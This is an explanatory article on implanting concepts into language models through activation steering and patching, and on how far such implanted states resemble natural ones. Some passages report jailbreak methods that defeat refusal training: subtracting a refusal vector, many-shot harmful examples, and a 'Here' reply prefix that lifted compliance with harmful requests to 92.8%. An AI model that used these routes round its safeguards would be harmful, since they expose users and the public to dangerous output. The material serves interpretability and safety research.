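# Implanting Concepts in Language Models by Activation Patching, and Telling Implants from Natural States

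## How a concept is put into a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and anyone who has the model's files can pause the computation, change some of those numbers and let it continue. An implant is a change that adds a chosen concept, such as bread or betrayal, to the computation when the input doesn't mention it. Many papers call this concept injection.

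Implanting a concept appeals to researchers because they know what they put in. In ordinary use, it is hard to establish what a model's internal numbers represent, so it is hard to check claims about them, whether the claims come from the model's answers about itself or from a tool that turns the numbers into words. With an implant, researchers can check such claims against the concept they put in. How far anyone should trust this check depends on how the implant works.

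### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mostly on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each vector.

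A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + fⱼ( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

Here h(i, j) is the activation at token position i after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes. Each position therefore carries a running sum, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions into the current one, and each head weights those positions in its own way. A feed-forward network then processes the result at that position alone. After the last layer, one more step converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

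Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so an edit at layer 20 stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The update at position i depends only on positions 1 to i, so attention can carry an edit to later tokens but not to earlier ones.

### Why a direction can stand for a concept

A vector of 5,376 numbers has a direction and a length in a space of 5,376 dimensions. Most implants rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models encode concepts as directions in this space. Under this hypothesis, one direction represents bread, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly bread affects what the later layers compute.

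Part of the evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from an activation. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes given only an activation's direction did about as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length stayed near chance. This held for every model and concept dataset tested.

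A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, so editing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) moved activations along a Paris direction, and a neutral story shifted toward the Eiffel Tower while staying fluent. When they held the single neuron most selective for a concept at a high value, the text got worse and the concept did not appear. The concept seems to be represented by a pattern across many activation values rather than by any single one.

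Still, a direction only approximates a concept. The usual measure of overlap between two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Across pairs of the 500 concept vectors that Macar and colleagues computed, the similarity averaged 0.032, close to the value for right angles. But the standard deviation was 0.281, so many pairs overlap noticeably, and pushing a model toward one concept often also pushes it slightly toward or away from others.

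### Patching and steering

Researchers have two ways to make an implant. In activation patching they run the model on a source text and save an activation. They then run it on a different, target text, and at a chosen position and layer they overwrite what the model has computed:

h_target(i, j) ← h_source(i′, j)

The positions i and i′ may differ because the two texts can have different lengths. The model then computes the rest of the target run from the altered activation.

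In activation steering nothing is overwritten. The researcher adds a concept vector v, a direction meant to stand for the concept, multiplied by a number α, the injection strength:

h ← h + αv

A toy example with three-number activations shows how patching differs from steering. Suppose the activation is (8, 0, 6) in the target run and (6, 3, 5) at the corresponding point in the source run, which processes a text about bread. Patching replaces the target activation with (6, 3, 5). This erases whatever the target run had computed at that point and copies in everything the source activation encodes, including the source sentence's grammar, its language and its place in the conversation. Steering with the vector (0, 3, 4) at α = 1 adds the concept to the original activation instead of replacing it, giving (8, 3, 10).

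Patching and steering are artificial in different ways. A patched activation comes from real text, but it is placed among activations from a different text. A steered activation fits its surroundings apart from the added vector, but the sum may be one that no text would produce. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their edited activations need not resemble those the model normally computes. They defend the practice because the residual stream is itself a sum and concepts behave roughly like directions.

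### The common recipe for a concept vector

Many studies that implant concepts take their vectors from a recipe that Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic used on its Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, starts from a very short chat in which a person writes "Tell me about bread." and the model is about to answer. He saves the activation at the last token before the answer begins, on the reasoning that the model has by then read the whole request. He does the same for 100 baseline words, among them gondolas, vinegar and justice, and averages the results. The concept vector is the difference:

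v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about …") over the baseline words

Anything the prompts share, such as the form of the request and the position in the chat, appears in both terms and cancels out. What remains should be specific to bread.

In the toy model, suppose the bread prompt gives (6, 3, 5) and three baseline words give (5, 1, 0), (7, −1, 2) and (6, 0, 1). The baseline average is (6, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the bread prompt's values leaves (0, 3, 4), the vector from the steering example. The subtraction cancels the first number, which is large for every prompt and so doesn't distinguish bread from other words. Different baseline words would change the average, and therefore the "bread" vector.

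Then the researcher has to choose a layer at which to inject the vector. Lindsey injects it at the layer he took it from, and in Claude Opus 4.1 a layer about two-thirds of the way through worked best. Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 of 62. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to recognize implants, and also chose a depth of about two-thirds. When they injected a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B, the model learned to claim an implant on every trial, including those without one.

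The choice of token positions varies more. Lindsey injects the concept from just before the question to the model through every token of its reply. Fonseca Rivera and Africa edit only the last token of the prompt. Lindsey tries strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The useful range is narrow, because the implant often has no visible effect on the answer at low strengths, while at high ones the model fixates on the concept or becomes incoherent. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed and named the implant in about 20% of trials.

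The recipe has variants. Fonseca Rivera and Africa subtract an average over 152 baseline words. Lindsey also builds some vectors from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, for instance a text in capital letters and a control text without them. Other researchers replace the subtraction with a different statistical method, which can produce a very different vector under the same concept's name. Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared vectors from several methods with those from the ordinary difference of averages. A vector taken from a logistic-regression probe had a cosine similarity of 0.856 to the standard one, while the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, had a similarity of only 0.287.

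### What a strength of 4 amounts to

Papers report α as a plain number with no common unit. Macar and colleagues scale the difference vector by α without normalizing it first. On Gemma3-27B these vectors have an average length of 4,664, so their usual α = 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. The lengths also vary between concepts, with a standard deviation of 982, so the same α adds a longer vector for some concepts than for others. Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise leave their vectors "deliberately unnormalized".

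Other researchers first shrink the vector to length 1 and then scale it to the activation it is about to join. In the version of Wu and colleagues the rule is

h ← h + c · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where the double bars denote length. A value of c = 0.5 always adds an arrow half as long as the activation itself. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also scale to the length of each token's own activation. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, use a typical length instead, the median over the tokens of an unedited prompt at that layer, so that their α = 4 means an addition four times as long as a typical activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, feed activations into a second language model that they train to answer questions about them, and they fix the factor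 at exactly 1. They add instead of replacing because replacement made activations grow excessively during training.

In a toy example, the activation (8, 0, 6) has length 10 and the vector (0, 3, 4) has length 5. A raw strength of 4 adds (0, 12, 16), which is twice the activation's length. A strength of 4 in units of the activation's length adds (0, 24, 32), which is four times its length. The fixed rule of Karvonen and colleagues adds (0, 6, 8), which is equal to its length.

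In real models, the ratio between the two lengths varies. Wu and colleagues found that a raw concept vector had between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation's length across models of the Qwen3 family, with no clear relation to model size. At those ratios, a raw strength of 4 adds a vector between about half the activation's length and slightly more than its full length. The variation within a single model can be far wider. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that raw vector length varies more than a hundredfold across layers.

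Measurement choices have already produced at least one misleading trend. Using raw vectors, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, Wu and colleagues found that steering grew steadily more effective from the smallest Qwen3 model to one of 14 billion parameters, which could be mistaken for an emergent ability. Correcting any one of the three choices removed the trend. With comparable units and a layer chosen on separate concepts, the effect was present at every size. Its slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate real increase is still possible.

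Scaling the added vector to the activation's length is the better convention, but it does not make two edits equivalent. Rubin and colleagues warn that additions of equal relative length may disrupt two versions of a model to different degrees. It also matters whether the vector is scaled to the activation's length at each token or to a typical length in models where lengths vary a lot from text to text, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports for the Gemma family. Bhalla and colleagues think α should be tuned separately for each method and model, and they compare methods by how far the activation has moved relative to its size. If a paper gives neither that distance nor the lengths of its vectors, the strengths it reports can be compared only with one another.

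### Changing the concept and keeping the language

Researchers have to test whether an implant changes only one thing. The word-translation study by Dumas and colleagues is a good example because it changes two things separately. Each prompt lists five words with their translations and then a sixth word without one, so the model's next token has to begin the missing translation. In the source prompt, the sixth word is the German for BOOK, to be translated into Italian, and in the target prompt it is the French for LEMON, to be translated into Chinese. The study uses Llama 2 7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, and averages its results over 200 such pairs of prompts.

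They first patched the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, one layer at a time. With patches at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. Patches at layers 12 to 16 changed only the language, making the favored answer *limone*, Italian for lemon. Patches at later layers also changed the concept, making the answer *libro*, Italian for book.

Dumas and colleagues' explanation is that the model determines the output language at this position several layers before the concept arrives. A patch at layer 13 therefore replaces "into Chinese" with "into Italian", but the concept of lemon, which comes from an earlier token, still arrives after layer 13 as usual.

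To change the concept but keep the original language, they moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote that position at a starting layer and every layer after it. For any starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". Patches that started at later layers had no effect, because by then the final position no longer drew on the word to be translated.

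These results fit two accounts of what the model does. It may represent the concept and the language independently, or it may have a separate German-book, Spanish-book and so on, with a route from each to each output language. Averaging tells the accounts apart. If the parts are independent, the activation for BOOK read in a given language is roughly z(book) + z(language), and the average over k languages is

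z(book) + (1/k) · [ z(language 1) + … + z(language k) ]

If a model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it, averaging activations for that concept across languages should preserve the concept and blur only the language. If the two are entangled, the average should mix language-specific representations and make translation worse. Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same concept from prompts with five different input languages and patched the result into a translation prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose. It did not rise when they averaged over different prompts in a single pair of languages, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. They found the same improvement in five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. When they patched the averaged activation into a dictionary-style prompt, the model wrote definitions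 about as good as those it wrote for the word itself, or better.

The concepts were simple ones with everyday names, and Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words with no equivalent in other languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) ran patching experiments on the multilingual model EuroLLM at successive stages of its training. They also found shared concept spaces, which appeared early. But when they checked the translations by hand, they found that some apparent gains were changes in behavior, such as choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, or translating a word spelled alike in both languages that the model had previously copied. A higher probability for the expected word therefore doesn't always mean a better grasp of the concept. This qualifies the averaging result, but not the results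 of swapping language and concept separately.

In the averaging experiment, the model translated an average of five activations better than a real activation, even though no single prompt had produced that average. An implant can therefore work very well without being a state that the model reaches by itself.

### From label to report

An implant experiment starts with a label, the word on the researcher's list. The recipe turns the label into a vector, or in patching, a copied activation takes the vector's place. The vector or activation alters the model's state, and the altered state leads to a report, either in the model's own words or from a tool. The score measures only whether the report matches the label, so any step in between can fail without the failure showing in the score.

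A vector meant to represent one concept can also pick up others from the examples used to make it. Xenos and colleagues tested this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. A vector made from the lopsided set by subtracting averages pointed mostly toward the topic rather than the concept, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction. Its steering score fell by 46% and recovered fully once they removed the topic direction. Lindsey acknowledges that his own vectors may also carry unintended meanings for the model.

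The vector is then used to edit the model's state, and an edit of the wrong size can ruin that state. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the effect of steering rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate values, and then declined as the output degraded. An edit can also implant the wrong concept if it is made in the wrong place. For example, a researcher who patched the last token of the BOOK prompt at layer 13 of Llama 2 and recorded "book" as the correct answer would have implanted "Italian".

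A model's report can also fail to reflect its internal state. Rubin and colleagues gave nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose training stages are public. They added a vector to the tokens of one sentence and asked the model to identify that sentence. Half of the vectors stood for concepts and half were random directions. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe on the last token of the prompt identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The information had reached the position where the model answers, but the model didn't use it. A wrong report is therefore poor evidence that the implant failed, and a right one can also mislead if the reporter could have gotten the word another way.

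A recurring question in research on implants is whether an implanted state is like a natural state, one that the model reaches from its text alone. When a model reads a recipe, every layer contributes to what it computes about bread, and the surrounding activations are consistent with it. An implant appears at one layer, often at several times the natural strength, in a conversation about something else. Lindsey notes that models never encounter this situation in training. If the two kinds of state differ in ways that matter, a model that handles implants well may handle its natural states badly, or the reverse.

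The other question is whether naming an implant correctly proves that an explanation is faithful, meaning that its claims are true of the model's state and depend on that state, and are not merely plausible given the input. This question applies to a model's reports about itself and to tools such as activation oracles (the question-answering models of Karvonen and colleagues) and natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from the description. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a shortcut called text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the input text from the activation and answers from that text alone. Using an implant may not rule out this shortcut. Although the implanted word is absent from the input, the vector usually comes from a prompt that contained it. A tool that outputs "bread" may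 have recovered that prompt without detecting how the model went on to use the concept.

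## What mathematics and geometry say about implanted and natural states

Under a strict definition, a state is natural only if some prompt produces exactly that activation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt reproduces an activation implanted by steering. "Almost surely" means that exceptions can exist but have probability zero. The proof's premises are that prompts are countable and that different prompts almost surely give different activations.

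### Each prompt has its own activation

A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts only up to some length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Activations are vectors of real numbers, which form a continuum. The activations that prompts produce are therefore isolated points in that continuum, and Mishra and colleagues call the gaps between them holes.

It is less obvious that different prompts give different activations, because some steps inside a model discard information. Normalization, for example, can turn vectors of different lengths into the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the premise for the activation at a prompt's last token. They take two different prompts, s and s′, and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of θ, the model's parameters:

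D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of hitting, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a parameter setting at which the two activations differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random parameters, which almost surely lie outside the set where the function is zero, and they show that gradient descent almost surely never moves the parameters onto it.

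The proof does not account for the rounding in real models, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, both far above the collision threshold of one millionth.

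Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. An activation oracle could therefore always recover the text in principle. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to the model's output probabilities.

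### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

A steering vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of moving a given activation exactly onto the activation of some prompt, because only finitely many vectors would do so. The formal proof reuses the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues. The squared distance between the steered activation and a natural one is a real-analytic function of the parameters and the vector together, and it is not identically zero.

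In practice, researchers compute the vector from the model's own activations, usually as a difference of means, so it might point exactly from one prompt's activation to another's. This happens when each side has only one prompt. If the vector is h(bread) − h(justice), adding it to the "justice" prompt's activation gives h(bread). Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts on each side. The vector is then a fixed function of the parameters, and they construct a parameter setting at which no match occurs.

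Mishra and colleagues' construction also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt on one side. They believe that all practical sets of prompts meet these conditions. Lindsey's recipe does not, because it uses a single prompt for the concept and all its prompts begin with "Tell me about". The published theorem therefore doesn't cover his vectors, though it very likely extends to them, since a proof needs only one parameter setting without a match.

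A researcher could also force one prompt's activation to match another's by adding the difference between them. Mishra and colleagues proved that if the researcher adds the same vector at the next token, the two runs almost surely diverge there. The match would last only if the runs differed by that same vector at every token. Choosing a new vector for each token would preserve the match, but that would just copy one run into the other.

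### Two searches for a matching prompt

No search can cover every prompt, but Mishra and colleagues tried two kinds of search on three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model had about a billion parameters or fewer. They subtracted a refusal vector so that the models answered harmful requests, and in separate runs added a vector for an "evil" persona. They tested each vector on ten prompts.

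The first test used SipIt, which recovered the prompts from natural activations, with a distance of about zero for the correct token. On steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was far away. Taking the nearest token at each position anyway usually recovered the original prompt, even at high injection strengths, and the models answered that prompt in their normal, unsteered way.

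SipIt only searches prompts of the same length as the original, so the other search added text in front. Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, which is a known way to get a model to stop refusing. The Llama model did comply more often with 32 or 64 examples. But its activations were closest to the steered ones when there were no examples, and the distance grew as examples were added. The distance also grew in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only slightly.

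This is weaker evidence than the proof because the distance reflects every difference between two activations, and 64 examples change much more than a model's readiness to refuse. A prompt could reproduce the shift along the refusal direction and still produce an activation that is farther away overall.

### What exact equality leaves out

The theorem sets no minimum size for an edit. Adding a billionth of a concept vector takes an activation off the set of prompt-reachable states just as surely as adding four times the vector. But leaving the set can matter little. SipIt still recovers the right prompt from activations that match no prompt exactly, provided the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between any two candidate tokens' activations.

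Ordinary computation can fail the exact test too. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on batches of inputs and had to accept near matches, because batching slightly changes a model's arithmetic. The distance was exactly zero only when they processed inputs one at a time. By the strict definition, then, a model's activations could count as unnatural merely because a server processed two requests together. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones.

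Small edits also tend to have small effects. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions where a small change to an activation hardly alters the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied these boundaries in six models. They rotated an early-layer activation toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which a late layer began to respond strongly. The models were slightly more sensitive to concept directions than to mixtures of two of them. The fitted curve implies that an activation has to be rotated about 5% further toward an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions than toward either one alone. Random directions showed no such pattern.

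The distance an edit moves an activation is therefore only a rough guide to the edit's effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a result from Gurnee, who replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random vectors at the same distance from the original activations did.

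Two different states can also have the same effect on what follows. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. Suppose an extra prompt token would enter this average with weight a₂ and content v₂. An existing token with weight a₁ and content v₁ can stand in for both if an edit gives it

weight a₁ + a₂ and content (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

The total weight and the weighted sum are then the same as with the extra token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, adding one vector to one token produces this match exactly. The proof holds for a single layer with the other activations fixed, and the paper doesn't extend it to a whole model. In the paper's experiments, the match generally became less accurate as the number of prompt tokens grew.

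Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their theorem is about internal states, and in one of their own experiments a text-only attack had nearly the same effect as steering. Making Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin its reply with "Here" raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. But in a version of the model with extra safety training, the "Here" attack never worked, while steering succeeded 91% of the time.

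### Patched activations

When a researcher copies a whole activation from another run, the activation is natural on its own, even by the strict definition, because a real prompt produced it. But different prompts give different activations, so only the source text produces the copied activation, while the activations before it come from the target text. No single prompt produces both unless the two texts are identical before the patched token.

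Copying the activations at every position would remove the mismatch, but the model would then continue the source run, and there would be no implant. A patch that puts a concept into a different text always creates a combination that no text produces. A model can still use such a combination sensibly. In word-translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues, Llama 2 combined the concept from one prompt with the output language of another.

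When researchers copy only part of an activation, the resulting activation can itself be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations of two numbers that fill a disc of radius r centered at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the disc's edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. They prove that enough such patches will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

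Grant and colleagues also measured real edits, including ones that add a difference of averages, and found that the edited activations lay farther from the natural distribution than natural samples did from one another. They consider this divergence pernicious if the edit works through computation that natural runs do not use, and harmless otherwise.

### Steering along the curve of natural activations

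Testing whether an edited activation lies in the region where natural ones are found is more useful than testing for exact equality. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using weekdays, months, letters and ages, whose order is known. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. The curve is a loop for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities.

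They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, replacing the model's own activation at each step and recording the output. One route was the straight line

h(t) = (1 − t) · h₀ + t · h₁, with t running from 0 to 1

and the other followed the fitted curve. As a toy example, put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center, so it is not close to any day. The midpoint of the arc lies on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

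The model's answers followed the same pattern. Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbors, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured this by adding up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of natural outputs along each route, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

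| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backward from a smooth path of natural outputs, searching for activations that would produce it without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. The search still led toward the curve. For weekdays, the path it found had an R² of 0.77 with the curve (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Ages gave the weakest fit, with 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

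*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts numbers from a distribution whose mean varies. Straight-line steering pushed its predictions far from any distribution of the right kind, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. Wurgaft and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted frames showed a blurred car or one in an ambiguous position.

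Almost every point on these curves fails Mishra and colleagues' exact test, because the curves run through averages and the gaps between them. The outputs were still close to natural ones, so closeness to the natural region, rather than exact equality, predicts behavior here.

The consequences for implants are less direct. Both routes end at the same average, so the experiment is not evidence against an edit that stops there, but implants often go much further. On the toy circle, adding four times the Monday-to-Thursday difference to Monday's position gives a point 6.8 radii from the center. It is also unclear what curve, if any, a concept like betrayal lies on. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts whose order they knew and examined only the next token. They list refusal and sycophancy as cases still to test. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for a known order by learning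 the shape from unlabeled activations.

### Moving an edited state back toward natural ones

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to repair steered activations for any concept. They trained a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on a billion activations that a language model produced while reading web text. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. To repair a steered activation, Luo and colleagues rescale it, mix it with an equal share of noise and let the diffusion model clean up the result in 20 steps:

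z = (1 − t) · h_steered + t · noise, with t = 0.5

The noise hides fine detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with detail typical of natural activations. Much of the steered concept remains. A larger t allows more correction but erases more of the edit.

The repaired activations can be only as natural as the distribution the diffusion model has learned. Luo and colleagues compared that distribution with real activations using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of points differ in their averages and spreads. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 5.93 between generated and real activations and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. The first distance is more than twice the second, which suggests a noticeable gap, although Luo and colleagues describe the generated activations as nearly indistinguishable from real ones.

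Even so, the repair made the text more fluent at the same strength of the concept, for sentiment vectors, personality trait vectors and directions from a sparse autoencoder. It helped most when the added vector was at least as long as a typical activation, as it is in some implant experiments. Some of the damage from strong steering therefore seems to come from pushing activations out of the natural region rather than from a badly chosen vector. However, Luo and colleagues judged success from the text, so their results do not show whether a repaired activation represents the concept as a natural one would.

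Their diffusion model also handles each token separately, so a whole activation copied from another run would count as natural, however badly it fitted its new context. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic, shifts activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They measured the shift by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. When they trained a small module to set the steering strength for each token from its activation, steering outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks. An implant that adds a constant vector throughout a reply, as Lindsey's does, probably differs in the same way from the effect of a prompt about the concept, even if each activation would look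 natural by itself.

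## Experiments on implants that work by an unnatural route

An edited model can give the expected answer through computation that it never uses on ordinary text. The experiment then looks like a success, but it gives no evidence of how the model normally handles the concept. Almost no steered activation matches one that a prompt produces, so an unnatural state can't be a fault in itself. The experiment's validity depends on how the later layers turn the edited state into an answer.

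### A patch along one direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an edit can take an unnatural route when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. If v is a vector of length 1 and v·h is how far the activation h extends along it, the patch is

h_patched = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

The part of the target activation at right angles to v stays as it was.

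Suppose an activation has two numbers and natural runs produce only two states, (−1, 0) for one value of a concept and (1, 0) for the other. The output reads only the second number, which is 0 in both states. Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal (1, 1), which at length 1 is v = (1, 1)/√2. The source extends 1/√2 along the diagonal and the target −1/√2, a difference of √2. Adding √2 times v means adding (1, 1):

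(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes, although this number never varies in natural runs. Patching the other way gives (0, −1) and moves the output in the opposite direction. A researcher would expect these same results if the diagonal represented the concept.

The diagonal combines two directions that have no effect on the output when patched separately. The two natural states differ along the horizontal direction, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call the vertical direction dormant because it could change the output, but natural runs don't vary along it. Patching along the horizontal gives (1, 0), as does copying the whole source activation, and the output stays 0. Patching along the vertical changes nothing. Of these patches, only the diagonal one changes the output, because it turns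 the horizontal difference between the states into a vertical change.

The output alone can't expose the trick. Makelov and colleagues built a small network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), with

output = 2 × (second number) + (third number)

With an input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third number, which normally carries the signal, gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, even though the third number still has its old value.

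### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to the other person, and the model should supply the missing name, "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and the later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

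They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the name's position. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They ran it on the hidden neurons of the layer-8 feed-forward network and, for comparison, on the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward network maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions form a null space, where changes don't affect its output. They removed the part of the direction in the null space and patched along the rest. The residual stream has no such null space, so they instead removed the part of that direction that the three main name-copying heads do not read.

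| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Each percentage is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that a patch removed. Above 100%, the preference reverses on average. All three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. In the feed-forward network, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

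When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, DAS found an even more effective direction, so the direction doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They expect such a direction in any feed-forward network that sits between two parts of a model where information passes from one to the other through the residual stream. The network's hidden activations preserve most of what the stream encodes, which provides the disconnected direction. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream, which provides the dormant one. They recommend running searches like DAS on the residual stream, because no signal can bypass a patch there, and testing the result in other ways besides measuring its effect on the answer.

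### The dispute over how common this is

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree that the geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, and nothing keeps this variation out of the next layer's null space. A direction that faithfully represents a concept can therefore have a disconnected part too, and a test that removes this part may reject the direction.

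Their example is the three-number network, where the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part of this direction that lies in the null space leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the patching formula requires a remainder of length 1, and this one is shorter. Wu, Geiger and colleagues state that rescaling it would widen the gap, but rescaling narrows the gap. At length 1, the remainder gives an output of 5, and the correct direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and both remainders point along it. So the toy network can't show whether the test is fair. In GPT-2, where the output has many dimensions, the test did separate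 the two directions.

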